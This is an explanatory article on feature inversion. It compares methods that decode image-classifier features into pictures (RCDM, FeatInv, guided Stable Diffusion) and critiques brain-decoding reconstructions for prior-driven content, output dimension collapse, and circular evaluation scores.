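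Bordes and colleagues treat an attribute as encoded in a feature vector if all samples for that vector share it, and as not encoded if it varies greatly among them. By this rule, the backbones keep a great deal, including an animal's pose and size, while the projectors lose much of it. Linear classifiers also did 8 to 10 percentage points better on backbone features than on projector features.

A second experiment tested the invariances more directly. Bordes and colleagues zoomed a photograph in or out, made it grey or changed its colours, then decoded its new features. Samples decoded from backbone features changed accordingly, although training had rewarded the network for giving such altered copies similar features. Samples decoded from projector features still reflected the object's size but mostly did not reflect greyscale or background colour. These changes are good evidence about the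 backbones, because the decoder stayed the same and its prior alone would not turn a picture grey. Moving the object up or down made little difference, partly as expected because the features had been averaged over positions.

A ResNet-50 trained with class labels also kept object size and background colours, but its samples varied more and often showed a different background. It was more sensitive to adversarial perturbations. When Bordes and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog so that the supervised network classified it as a lion, the samples showed lions, whereas with the self-supervised networks they still showed dogs until the alteration became visible to people.

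### When the rule fails

The rule assumes that the samples come from the true posterior. Bordes and colleagues checked how well the samples match the target by re-encoding each one and ranking ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs by how close their features were to the sample's. If the match is good, the photograph that supplied the target features should rank first. Its mean rank was between 1.00 and 1.16 for four self-supervised networks, but 5.65 for the supervised one.

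Bordes and colleagues explain that supervised training gives photographs of the same class similar features, so a small error can change which photograph is nearest. This is plausible, but even small errors mean the samples are not exact preimages. So although the supervised network's features seemed to contain the least information about the background, some of the variety in its samples may come from the decoder.

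They also found a clear case in which the decoder was at fault. An RCDM trained on ImageNet produced poor reconstructions from the features of street-scene maps in which each colour marks a kind of object. A second RCDM, trained on such maps with the self-supervised network unchanged, reconstructed them almost exactly, so the features did contain the layout. The BigGAN experiment with rotated animals lacked this control of retraining the decoder.

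The training pictures limit what any such decoder can produce. *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models* (2026) trains separate decoders on photographs of churches and of celebrities. The church decoder's output will probably look like a church whatever features it is given.

Unusual combinations in decoded images are easier to interpret. When Bordes and colleagues decoded a parrot's features from a self-supervised network trained for only one pass through its data, they got vehicles in the parrot's colours. The decoder invented the vehicles, but the colours must have come from the features, because a decoder relying on typical vehicles would not choose them. Another network, trained only on differently cropped copies of photographs, reached 95% accuracy on the training photographs but about 20% on new ones. Samples decoded from its features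 for a guitar kept the guitar's colours but not its shape, which suggests that the network had learned to rely on colour and texture.

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) later applied the same rule to a network that predicts the features of a hidden part of a picture. The samples showed a bird's back or the top of a car in a consistent pose, but the background and fine details varied. However, the decoder received only the average of the predicted features over all positions, which may have removed details that the network had predicted correctly.

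### FeatInv: adding features to a frozen model

Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, kept the features' spatial arrangement and used an existing image generator instead of training one from scratch. The generator is MiniSD, a version of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion that produces pictures of 256 × 256 pixels. Its weights stay frozen. The pipeline has these steps:

1. Pass a photograph through the classifier and take the last grid of features before pooling. For ResNet50 this is 7 × 7 × 2,048, or 100,352 numbers.
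2. Enlarge the grid to 32 × 32 by interpolating between neighbouring positions.
3. Use a small convolutional network to convert it to 320 channels, the format that MiniSD uses internally.
4. Feed the result into MiniSD through a ControlNet.
5. Start from random noise and remove it in 50 steps, with the same prompt for every picture: "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image".

A ControlNet is a trainable addition to a frozen diffusion model. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, developed it to control pictures with sketches, outlines or human poses. It copies some of the model's blocks of layers and adds the output of each copy to the original:

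y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ_c)).

F is a block with input x and frozen weights Θ, Θ_c are the weights of the trainable copy, and c is the added information, here the features. Z₁ and Z₂ are convolutional layers whose weights all start at zero. The second term is therefore zero at first, so the block behaves as it did before the copy was added. As training changes the weights of Z₁ and Z₂, the features begin to affect the picture.

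This design makes training stable, but a ControlNet therefore produces convincing pictures before it has learned to use c. Zhang and colleagues observed that their models began to follow the added input abruptly, usually within 10,000 training steps. The quality of a FeatInv picture is thus not evidence that any of its content came from the classifier.

Neukirch and colleagues trained a separate ControlNet for each classifier, using the ordinary noise-prediction loss and three passes through ImageNet. They reconstructed 10,000 validation photographs, ten per class. For comparison, they also trained ControlNets on pooled features, copying the single pooled vector to every position of the grid.

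They tested ResNet50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, and SwinV2, a vision transformer. The table gives the median cosine similarity over positions between the original's features and the reconstruction's, the share of reconstructions whose most likely class matched the original's, and the FID.

| Classifier | Features | Cosine similarity | Same top class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Spatial | 0.40 | 63% | 12.3 |
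| ConvNeXt | Spatial | 0.61 | 76% | 7.1 |
| SwinV2 | Spatial | 0.57 | 81% | 11.6 |
| ResNet50 | Pooled | 0.09 | 22% | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | Pooled | 0.18 | 18% | 31.0 |
| SwinV2 | Pooled | 0.14 | 23% | 36.2 |

The reconstructions from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 look very similar to the originals, including their colours and fine details. Those from ResNet50 usually have the right content in the right places, but less accurate colours and textures. Those from pooled features often show the right kind of scene with a different composition.

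Most of the gap between spatial and pooled features may come from the decoder rather than from information that pooling removes. These classifiers compute their class scores from the pooled features, so those features fully determine the top class. A match of 18% for ConvNeXt therefore means the decoder failed to use information in its input. Copying one vector to 1,024 positions may be a poor way to supply that information. The cosine similarity is also an unfair test, because it compares features position by position and the pooled decoder has no information about positions.

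Neukirch and colleagues attribute the difference between ResNet50 and the two newer networks mainly to the features themselves, and contrast older with newer architectures, but two results in their appendix complicate this. A ResNet50 trained with a newer procedure reached a similarity of 0.50 and a class match of 68%, closing about half the similarity gap to ConvNeXt without a change of architecture. When they replaced the small network in step 3 with a more flexible one, the similarity for SwinV2 fell from 0.57 to 0.37 and the class match from 81% to 55%. The classifier was the same, so this drop is due to the decoder alone, and it is nearly as large as the gap between ResNet50 and ConvNeXt.

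### Why agreement between classifiers is weak evidence

Neukirch and colleagues tested whether the reconstructions depended on one classifier's peculiarities by passing them through the other two. They counted how often each classifier's top class was the same for the reconstruction and the original photograph. They also generated pictures with unmodified MiniSD from prompts that gave only a class name and its broader category, such as "tench" and "cyprinid". The last row shows how often each classifier recognized the named class in these pictures.

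| Source of the picture | Judged by ResNet50 | Judged by ConvNeXt | Judged by SwinV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 features | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| ConvNeXt features | 72% | 76% | 80% |
| SwinV2 features | 77% | 79% | 81% |
| Class name only | 68% | 71% | 72% |

The first three rows show that FeatInv's pictures work almost as well for classifiers that were not used to make them, so the pictures are not patterns that only one network recognizes.

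But the test can't show that the details in a picture came from the features. If a photograph shows a toucan on a bare branch and the decoder extracts only "toucan" from the features, it might draw a typical toucan among leaves. All three classifiers would probably recognize a toucan in both pictures, even though the decoder invented the leaves, the pose and the exact pattern of the feathers. The pictures in the last row were made from class names and have no connection to any particular photograph, yet the classifiers recognized them more often than they agreed on reconstructions from ResNet50's features.

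The comparison is not exact, because the last row counts correct answers while the others count matches with a prediction that may be wrong. Still, reconstructions from SwinV2's features score within 9 percentage points of what the class name alone achieves. The layout of the pictures is better evidence that FeatInv uses more than the class, because a class name does not determine where the toucan sits.

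Another part of the result comes from a setting called the guidance scale, β. Stable Diffusion makes two noise predictions, ε_c with the condition and ε_u without it, and combines them:

ε = ε_u + β(ε_c − ε_u).

With β = 1 this equals ε_c, and larger values exaggerate the effect of the condition. Neukirch and colleagues chose the values with the best FID, which were 1.75 for spatial features and 8 for pooled ones. They describe β as controlling the influence of the text, which describes a detailed, professional picture regardless of what the photograph looks like. With ConvNeXt's spatial features, higher values led to more saturated colours and distorted shapes, so a vivid colour in a reconstruction may be partly due to β as well as the features. With pooled features, pictures looked natural only at a high β, so their realism is weak evidence of what the classifier kept.

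The prior is also visible in reconstructions of artworks, which differ in style from ImageNet photographs. The decoder mostly preserved the artworks' content but changed their style more than it did for photographs.

### Editing features to see what they stand for

Neukirch and colleagues also used FeatInv to interpret groups of features. They first used a method called multi-dimensional concept discovery to split the feature vector at each position into several parts, φ = φ₁ + φ₂ + …, each confined to its own set of directions. Researchers call such a part a "concept", though the method does not say what it represents. To find out, they reduced one part to a quarter of its strength:

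φ′ = φ − 0.75 φᵢ.

They decoded φ and φ′ from the same random noise and measured how much each pixel's colour changed. They repeated this with five different noise patterns and took the median change at each pixel. For photographs of the indigo bunting, a small blue bird, ConvNeXt's features had three parts. Weakening one mainly changed the sky and background, another the bird's head and breast, and the third the branches and leaves.

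The noise and the decoder are the same for both pictures, so the difference must come from the edit. But the highlighted region may not be what the part encodes. The weakened features may not correspond to any real photograph, in which case the decoder has to fill in something plausible and may alter neighbouring regions too. Neukirch and colleagues found that strengthening a part worked less well than weakening it, and suspect that strengthening produced larger values than any the decoder was trained on. The method also doesn't show whether ConvNeXt needs the part to recognize a bunting. Testing that would require measuring how the class scores change.

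Bordes and colleagues had earlier edited the features of a photograph of a dog wearing clothes. They found the features that were most often non-zero among the photograph's nearest neighbours, which were mostly dogs without clothes, and set them to zero. RCDM then produced various clothes with no dog. When they instead replaced these features with those of another dog, the samples showed that dog in clothes it had not worn. The second edit is more convincing, because a feature vector with many zeros is further from anything in the training data.

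Two reconstructions that start from the same noise are comparable, but neither is the original photograph. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) solves this by running a diffusion model backwards. Given the photograph and its features, the model produces a noise-like code in 20 steps. Decoding this code with the same features gives the photograph back, and decoding it with edited features gives an altered version. Like the variable v in Rombach and colleagues' decoder, the code holds whatever the features leave out. Because the code is as large as the image and could hold all of it, recovering the photograph is not evidence about the features.

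### Steering Stable Diffusion without training a decoder

In *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025, revised 2026), Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues generate an image with Stable Diffusion, without training a decoder. They correct the image at every step so that its features move closer to the target.

Their method builds on Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*. The usual obstacle to this kind of guidance is that a classifier learns from clean pictures, so its gradient is of little use on a picture that is still mostly noise. Bansal and colleagues therefore apply the classifier to a prediction of the finished picture. Rearranging the formula for adding noise gives this prediction at any step:

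ẑ = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε_θ(z_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t.

The letter z replaces x because Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, a grid of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers. A fixed network then turns the grid into pixels. Call the resulting picture x̂. With Φ for the classifier up to the chosen layer and φ for the target, the feature error is

L = ‖Φ(x̂) − φ‖².

Shirahama and colleagues add its gradient to the predicted noise:

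ε′ = ε_θ(z_t, t) + w ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to z_t and w = 4. They use ε′ instead of ε_θ in the ordinary denoising step:

z_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (z_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε′) + √β_t Δ.

Here β_t is the amount of noise for step t (unrelated to the guidance scale), α_t is 1 − β_t, ᾱ_t is the product of all α up to step t, and Δ is fresh noise. Because the step subtracts ε′ from z_t, adding the gradient to the predicted noise moves the picture against the gradient, which lowers the feature error.

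The full procedure for one picture is:

1. Fill the grid with random noise.
2. Predict the noise and compute the finished picture x̂ that this prediction implies.
3. Pass x̂ through the classifier and measure the feature error.
4. Compute the gradient by backpropagation through the classifier and Stable Diffusion. Rescale it to the same length as the predicted noise, and limit extreme values to three standard deviations from the mean.
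5. Take the denoising step with ε′.
6. Add noise again to return to the previous noise level, and repeat steps 2 to 5. Do this 1,000 times at each of the first five noise levels, where the layout takes shape, and eight times at each of the others.
7. Of all the pictures x̂ along the way, keep the one with the lowest feature error.

With 1,000 noise levels, this comes to 12,960 gradient calculations.

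### Gradient search with a learned prior

Mahendran and Vedaldi's search also followed the gradient of a feature error, together with the gradient of a smoothness penalty. In the guided method, the denoising step takes the place of that penalty. Substituting ε′ into the formula for z_{t−1} makes this visible:

z_{t−1} = (ordinary denoising step) − w · (1 − α_t)/√(α_t(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ∇L.

The first part makes the picture more like the ones Stable Diffusion was trained on, and the second brings its features closer to the target. Bordes and colleagues explain that gradient search alone, which lacks the first part, finds images that have the right features but don't look like photographs, while an ordinary diffusion model, which lacks the second, makes realistic pictures with unrelated features.

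Bayes' theorem has the same two parts. In terms of gradients of logarithms, it becomes

∇ log p(z_t | φ) = ∇ log p(z_t) + ∇ log p(φ | z_t).

Ho and colleagues point out that the noise prediction acts like a learned gradient of the probability of images, so it can supply the first term on the right. The feature error replaces the second. If both were exact, the method would draw samples from the posterior. But Shirahama and colleagues chose the rescaling and the weight to produce stable images with low feature error, so the share of runs that give a particular result is not its posterior probability, as is also the case with gradient search.

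The two parts can also conflict. Bansal and colleagues found that weak guidance sometimes gave realistic pictures that matched the target poorly, while stronger guidance pushed the picture away from natural images faster than the denoiser could correct it. Repeating each step, as in step 6 above, helped with both problems. Bansal and colleagues also proposed directly optimizing the predicted picture before each step, but Shirahama and colleagues dropped this because it often corrupted the images.

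### A closer match, but not always a better picture

Shirahama and colleagues compared their method with RCDM on the 2,048 pooled features of a supervised ResNet-50, using 100 photographs from ImageNet and 100 from COCO. Three graduate students rated every picture from 1 (no main object recognizable) to 4 (acceptably similar to the original). For reference, the table also gives the distance from the target to the closest other photograph in the full dataset.

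| Picture | Mean squared feature distance | Rating, ImageNet | Rating, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided diffusion, best picture in the run | 8.6 | 2.40 | 2.22 |
| Guided diffusion, last picture in the run | 24.4 | – | – |
| Nearest real photograph | 70.7 | – | – |
| RCDM | 277.2 | 2.40 | 1.86 |

RCDM's pictures were plausible, but their squared distance from the target ResNet-50 features was on average almost four times that of the nearest real photograph in the dataset. Guided diffusion came closer than the nearest photograph in all but five of the 200 cases. This comparison favors guided diffusion because it uses the best picture from each run, but even the last pictures matched the features much better than RCDM's.

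Bordes and colleagues had described RCDM's samples as faithful to the features, which is compatible with the new figures. They measured whether the original photograph was the nearest one to a sample, and the nearest photograph can still be far away. Their closest distances were for self-supervised networks, and their ranking was worst for the supervised one. The new figures strengthen the suspicion that much of the variety in RCDM's samples for supervised features came from the decoder.

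A better feature match did not always bring a better rating. Guided diffusion and RCDM tied on ImageNet, although guided diffusion had about one thirty-second of the squared feature error. On COCO, guided diffusion did clearly better. Shirahama and colleagues suggest that RCDM had an advantage on ImageNet because it was trained on ImageNet photographs. If so, part of its rating there comes from having learned what ImageNet pictures typically look like. The rating scale also combines realism with similarity to the original, so a realistic picture with the wrong details and an accurate but distorted one can get the same score. In addition, there were only three raters, all from one field.

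Most pictures from guided diffusion had visible faults. The most common rating was 2, which meant recognizable objects but major unrealism, and about 17% of ratings for ResNet-50 were 1. The method did somewhat better on features from CLIP's image encoder, where about 90% of ratings were 2 or higher and every picture matched the target more closely than the nearest real photograph did. But one picture lacked a rocking chair, one of the main objects in the original, a wolf had impossible anatomy, and a grey fox was unrecognizable even though the picture matched the target very closely.

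Shirahama and colleagues take the wolf as a hint that CLIP's features carry little information about anatomy. The picture shows that CLIP's encoder gives a malformed wolf nearly the same features as a real one, but the small remaining difference could be what distinguishes the two. The malformed wolf may also be a milder version of the noise-like preimages that gradient search finds, in which case the cause is a prior too weak to exclude it. A stronger diffusion model might find a normal wolf whose features match even more closely.

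The low feature error makes one kind of failure easy to detect. CLIP converts captions as well as pictures into features, and Shirahama and colleagues tried to decode the features of 100 captions. The resulting pictures did not resemble the photographs the captions described, and the mean squared distance from their features to the target features was 66.3, compared with less than 0.1 when the target features came from photographs. Rescaling the caption features to the typical length of a photograph's features reduced the distance to 2.5, but the pictures remained poor. They conclude that no real images have features close to those of the captions. A trained decoder would also return a picture for a caption's features, but one would have to re-encode the picture to notice the mismatch.

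### Cost, feature error and invention

| Method | Training for each network | Match for ResNet-50 | Source of the image prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCDM | A whole diffusion model | Squared distance 277.2 | ImageNet or another chosen dataset |
| FeatInv | 90 to 120 GPU-hours | Cosine similarity 0.40 | Stable Diffusion, then ImageNet |
| Guided diffusion | None | Squared distance 8.6 | Stable Diffusion |

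RCDM takes the most computation to train. Shirahama and colleagues cite 150 to 1,000 GPU-days for the kind of diffusion model it is based on. Training FeatInv takes two GPUs 45 to 60 hours for each layer of each classifier, after which it takes about four seconds per picture. Guided diffusion needs no training but takes about two and a half hours per picture. Ignoring differences between the processors, FeatInv uses less total GPU time than guided diffusion after roughly 35 to 50 pictures.

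The feature errors of RCDM and guided diffusion can be compared directly with each other but not with FeatInv's, which is computed over the full grid of features instead of the pooled vector and uses cosine similarity, ignoring length. None of these numbers measures how close the pictures are to the original photograph. *REPA-G* (2026), which also steers a diffusion model with visual features at generation time, reports PSNR, a measure of that closeness, alongside cosine similarity.

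RCDM and FeatInv can invent the most detail, including detail that contradicts the features, because neither compares the picture with the features while generating it. FeatInv's inventions are probably more convincing, because Stable Diffusion, which was trained on billions of pictures, gives it a richer prior. But FeatInv also uses a full grid of features, which leaves less of the layout to invent.

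Guided diffusion corrects only details that conflict with the features. If the features don't record an apple's colour, changing the colour doesn't change the feature error, so the gradient doesn't push it towards red or green, and the colour comes from Stable Diffusion. A picture with a very low feature error can therefore still contain any number of such invented details. Comparing pictures generated from different noise can reveal them, but generating ten takes about a day with guided diffusion, compared with less than a minute with FeatInv.

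## False reconstructions in brain decoding

Neuroscientists use feature inversion to reconstruct what a person was looking at during a brain scan. They use the scan to predict the features a vision network would compute for the picture, and a generator turns the predicted features into an image. The generators are the same kinds of network as the decoders for classifier features. The experimenters know which picture the person saw. In some of the most realistic results, much of the content came from the generator and the choice of test pictures.

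### From a scan to a picture

The scans come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Shen, Horikawa and colleagues (2019), in *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity*, combined fMRI with gradient search. Their method, now known as iCNN, has four steps:

1. Scan a person who is looking at 1,200 photographs, and compute VGG19's features for the same photographs.
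2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the features from the voxels. This regression is the "translator".
3. Scan the person looking at a new picture and predict its features at many layers.
4. Search for an image whose features match the predicted ones.

The search can change the pixels directly, or it can change the input z of a learned generator G. Horikawa and Kamitani (2022), in *Attention modulates neural representation to render reconstructions according to subjective appearance*, followed the same procedure with a generator for FC7 from Dosovitskiy's public code. *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* (2025) gives the original loss as

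z* = argmin over z of Σ_l γ_l ‖Φ_l(G(z)) − u_l‖²,

where u_l stands for the predicted features at layer l and γ_l for the weight of that layer.

Two pipelines from 2023 use diffusion models instead. Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto built one around Stable Diffusion, and *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion* (Ozcelik and VanRullen, 2023) introduced the other, Brain-Diffuser. Both first predict an autoencoder's features and decode them into a rough picture of the overall layout. They also predict CLIP text features, which in training come from five captions for each photograph. Brain-Diffuser uses CLIP image features as well. The diffusion model then reworks the rough picture to fit the CLIP features.

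### Test pictures of new kinds

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, tested iCNN and both text-guided pipelines, Takagi and Nishimoto's and Brain-Diffuser, on two datasets, using one participant from each. The text-guided pipelines had already been tested on the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which has about 30,000 brain samples per person, recorded while people looked at COCO photographs. Deeprecon, the dataset from the iCNN study, has about 8,000. Its test photographs belong to categories absent from the training set, and it also includes artificial images such as simple geometric shapes. Deeprecon had no captions, so Shirakawa and colleagues paid crowd workers to write five for each training photograph.

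On NSD, Brain-Diffuser reproduced most of the layout and content of the test pictures. Takagi and Nishimoto's pipeline did somewhat worse than in the original paper but still got the content right, and iCNN captured the main structures. On Deeprecon, the text-guided pipelines still produced realistic pictures, but these resembled the originals much less. These pipelines returned realistic but incorrect pictures even when the person had looked at a plain geometric shape. The iCNN reconstructions stayed faithful on both datasets.

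Deeprecon's smaller size may have hurt the text-guided pipelines, although iCNN used the same scans. Shirakawa and colleagues judged these results by eye, and two of them, Kei Majima and Yukiyasu Kamitani, had also helped develop iCNN, the method that did best.

### About 40 kinds of photograph

To find out why NSD was easier, Shirakawa and colleagues plotted the CLIP text features of its photographs with UMAP, a method that places similar feature vectors close together on a map. The photographs formed about 40 clusters, and a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis" could describe each one. Training and test photographs shared these clusters. For many test photographs, the training set also contained pictures with nearly the same layout.

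A translator could therefore do well on NSD by recognizing the cluster. Shirakawa and colleagues checked whether the predicted features were closer to the test picture's features than to those of any of the 8,859 training pictures. This almost never happened with CLIP features, but it happened moderately often with features from VGG19's middle layers. If the 40 clusters were equally large, even a translator that always found the right cluster and then guessed would succeed only about once in 220 attempts, so a result near 0% is compatible with perfect recognition of clusters.

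Shirakawa and colleagues tested more directly how much the translator depends on familiar clusters. They left out one cluster at a time, such as skiing, trained the translator on the rest, and tested it on the missing cluster. As a control, they trained it on the same number of pictures without excluding the cluster. Leaving the cluster out greatly reduced how often the right cluster could be identified from the predicted features, in many cases to 0%. The translator instead placed the unfamiliar pictures in clusters it had been trained on.

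### Why predictions stay near the training pictures

This failure has a mathematical explanation. Write y_i for the features of training picture i. A linear regression that predicts all features from the same voxels gives, for any new scan,

ŷ = Σ_i m_i y_i,

where the weights m_i depend on the scan. Every prediction is thus a weighted sum of the features of the training pictures.

Suppose one feature is 1 for red and −1 for green, and another is 1 for an apple and −1 for a pear. If all training pictures show red apples (1, 1) or green pears (−1, −1), any weighted sum of their features consists of two equal numbers, so the translator can never predict a green apple (−1, 1), even if its scan clearly differs from a red apple's. Adding green apples to the training pictures lets the translator predict them. It can then also predict red pears (1, −1), whose features are −1 times those of a green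 apple.

Shirakawa and colleagues call the problem "output dimension collapse". *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review by a separate group (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), points out that the formula strictly limits predictions only when there are fewer training pictures than features. With more pictures, the regression still favours the directions in which the training features vary most, so predictions tend to fall near the clusters.

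In simulations with 500,000 training examples, Shirakawa and colleagues found that a translator trained on few clusters never recognized a new cluster, but one trained on enough clusters recognized new ones as well as familiar ones. The number of clusters needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of features. More scans of the same 40 kinds of photograph would therefore help little, but a wider range of photographs could help a lot.

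Another remedy is to predict each feature from its own small set of voxels, which lets the features vary more independently. The Kamitani Lab's announcement *"Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse" published in TMLR* (2026) describes a mathematical analysis in which Kenya Otsuka, Yoshihiro Nagano and Kamitani show how such sparse mappings make it possible to reconstruct new kinds of pictures from few scans. Shen and colleagues had already selected voxels this way, which may partly explain why iCNN worked on Deeprecon.

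### Realistic pictures from shuffled scans

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five pictures for each scan and showed the one most similar to the original. To test the effect of this selection, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values in the NSD test scans, separately for each voxel, across pictures. Every voxel kept its usual range of values, but the scans no longer contained any information about which picture the person had seen. When they fed the shuffled scans to the translators, generated five pictures for each and kept the one most similar to the original, they still got convincing matches.

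They give examples but no success rate, so it is unclear how often this works. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, use a formula that helps estimate the rate. If one attempt without any information succeeds with probability γ, at least one of m independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − γ)^m. Suppose the pictures fall evenly into 40 clusters and success means hitting the right one. At least one of five attempts then succeeds 12% of the time. With a looser standard that one random picture in five would meet, the figure is 67%. Some of the matches from shuffled scans may thus be luck, and others may be less similar to the original than they first seem.

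The selection affected the pictures Takagi and Nishimoto showed, but it does not explain their identification scores, for which they averaged the similarity over all five pictures. They also reported in 2023 that they could identify the original better from layout and text features together than from text features alone. This suggests that their pipeline used more than the subject of the picture, although NSD's test photographs also resemble its training photographs in layout.

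The experiment also shows that a realistic appearance is weak evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. Kamitani and Shirakawa assume, for illustration, that a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95% of the time and a false one 90% of the time. A realistic appearance then multiplies the odds that the reconstruction is genuine by only 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06.

### The recovery check

A false reconstruction can be the fault of the translator or the generator. Shirakawa and colleagues tested the generator alone with a "recovery check":

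1. Take a test picture and compute its true features with the networks that the pipeline uses.
2. Give the generator these features in place of the ones predicted from a scan.
3. Compare the resulting image with the original picture.

The result shows roughly how good the pipeline could be if the translator made no errors. iCNN's images closely resembled the originals. The text-guided pipelines returned images with a similar meaning but a different appearance, so even a perfect translator would not have made their reconstructions accurate.

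Shirakawa and colleagues also checked each kind of Brain-Diffuser feature separately. The autoencoder features from the first stage gave images very similar to the originals, but the images that the diffusion model decoded from the CLIP features differed greatly from the originals. The second stage can therefore replace correct details from the first stage with invented ones.

The check does not show whether the missing details are absent from the features or whether the generator fails to use them. A caption like "a giraffe in a field" does not specify most of the picture, so features computed from captions probably lack the details. CLIP's image features contain more detail, since Allakhverdov and colleagues used a trained decoder to reconstruct fairly accurate pictures from a full grid of them.

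It is also easier for iCNN to pass because it receives features from VGG19's early layers, which nearly determine the picture. Shirakawa and colleagues therefore repeated the check with one layer at a time:

| Image prior in the search | Deepest of VGG19's 19 layers with reasonable recovery |
|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | about the 11th |
| Deep Image Prior | 13th |
| Generator trained on photographs | 15th |

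The features at each layer are the same in all three rows, so the gain from the 11th to the 15th layer comes from the prior. Some of this gain may be typical detail that happens to be right, and testing on pictures with unusual details would reveal this.

### Scoring a picture with the features used to make it

Many brain-decoding studies report *pairwise identification*, which measures how often a reconstruction is more similar to its own original than to another test picture. Guessing gives 50%. Suppose the test set has k equally large categories and the reconstruction gets only the category right. It then wins half of the comparisons within its category and a share q of the others, so the expected score is

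0.5/k + (1 − 1/k) q.

With q = 1, this is 75% for two categories and 98.75% for 40. A method can therefore score very high on NSD even if it gets nothing right beyond the category. Even when Shirakawa and colleagues left a whole cluster out of training and the translator failed to recognize it, pairwise identification accuracy often stayed above 50%.

Identifying the original image from a reconstruction is more informative when there are many similar alternatives. In another example, Kamitani and Shirakawa assume that a genuine reconstruction is correctly matched to its original among 100 candidates 90% of the time, and a false one 1% of the time. A correct match then multiplies the odds that the reconstruction is genuine by 90.

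Identification accuracy also depends on the similarity measure. Naoko Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima (2024) extended iCNN to reconstruct pictures that people imagined, adding CLIP features to the search and random noise to its final steps. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, reran the public code for ten natural pictures with only the CLIP features predicted from the scans. The reconstructions looked very different from the originals. Pairwise identification was about 75% when they measured similarity with CLIP features but close to 50% with pixel correlation.

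The 75% score is a circular measure of how good the reconstructions are. The search made each reconstruction's CLIP features match the predicted ones, so comparing CLIP features mostly tests the predictions. If the predicted features are closer to those of the correct original than to those of another picture, the reconstruction will usually be matched to the correct original, whatever it looks like. The score is some evidence that the scans contain information about the imagined picture, perhaps only its category, but it does not show that the reconstruction resembles that picture. Shuffling the scans would not expose the problem, because the score should then drop to 50%, as it would with an independent measure.

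The low pixel score is also inconclusive. In figures Zhang and colleagues compiled from the 2019 iCNN study, reconstructions of imagined artificial shapes scored 51.9% by pixel correlation and 83.2% by human judgment. Small shifts in position may explain much of the gap, as with the zebra stripes.

Koide-Majima and colleagues defend their evaluation in an undated *FAQ (English)*, which does not address the reanalysis. They say they scored each method with the similarity measure it was based on, to make the comparison fair, and report 75.3% for their method and 50.3% for iCNN. This gives both methods the same kind of advantage. The low score for iCNN shows that circular scoring does not guarantee a high score when the predicted features contain little information. But the two percentages come from different measures, so they do not show which method's pictures look more like the originals.

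Shirakawa and colleagues tested the method with and without the CLIP features and the added noise, using measures the search had not optimized, such as LPIPS. Neither addition brought a consistent improvement. The noise was meant to turn the search into sampling from the posterior, but it changed the pixel values by only about 5 out of 255 on average. The final picture is therefore practically what an ordinary search would produce, and it reveals little about which other pictures would fit. Kamitani and Shirakawa, who both took part in the reanalysis, say that it was still under review in 2026.

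### A later comparison with human judges

Zhang and colleagues accept the findings on output dimension collapse, identification scores and the recovery check. They also compiled results from NSD-Imagery, a later benchmark of seen and imagined pictures, for which 500 people judged reconstructions. Each person chose between two reconstructions, and the wrong one was made by the same pipeline from a different scan. Both look equally realistic, so realism that comes from the generator's prior does not help people choose correctly. The table gives the percentage of correct choices; guessing would give 50%.

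| Pipeline | Shapes, seen | Scenes, seen | Shapes, imagined | Scenes, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCNN | 75.9% | 73.2% | 66.8% | 70.0% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8% | 88.5% | 68.2% | 82.7% |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 49.0% | 50.2% | 57.3% | 48.3% |

Shirakawa and colleagues concluded that text-guided reconstructions largely combine classification into familiar categories with content made up by the generator. Takagi and Nishimoto's overall results do not differ significantly from chance, which supports this criticism of their pipeline. Brain-Diffuser does better than the criticism would suggest. Its score on simple shapes, which are unlike its training photographs, shows that it recovers some information about unfamiliar pictures. This information probably comes from the autoencoder stage, which passed the recovery check.

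Brain-Diffuser's large lead on scenes is weaker evidence of accurate detail. Five of the six scenes come from NSD's collection, and the wrong alternative may show a different kind of scene, so getting the category right could be enough to win the comparison. Zhang and colleagues suggest also feeding the pipeline a scan for a different picture of the same category. If the score does not fall, the pipeline has recovered only the category.

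### Exact features and predicted features

Inverting a classifier does not require a translator, because anyone can compute the features exactly for any number of photographs. Output dimension collapse in the translator therefore cannot occur. An inaccurate brain reconstruction may be due to a noisy scan, a poor translator, features that lack the detail, or a poor generator. With a classifier, only the features or the decoder can be the cause. Decoding a photograph's true features is already a recovery check, so a poor result still does not show whether the features lack the information or the decoder is weak.

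Exact features also make re-encoding more useful. In brain decoding, the target features contain errors, so matching them more closely can make the picture worse.

A decoder for classifier features can also add realistic content that is not in its input. Dosovitskiy and Brox had obtained images like blurry photographs from random values in AlexNet's fully connected layers, much as shuffled brain scans produced realistic pictures. Overlap between training and test pictures is also a concern with classifiers, because ImageNet's validation photographs show the same 1,000 classes as its training photographs. A decoder can therefore get many details right by producing a typical member of the class.

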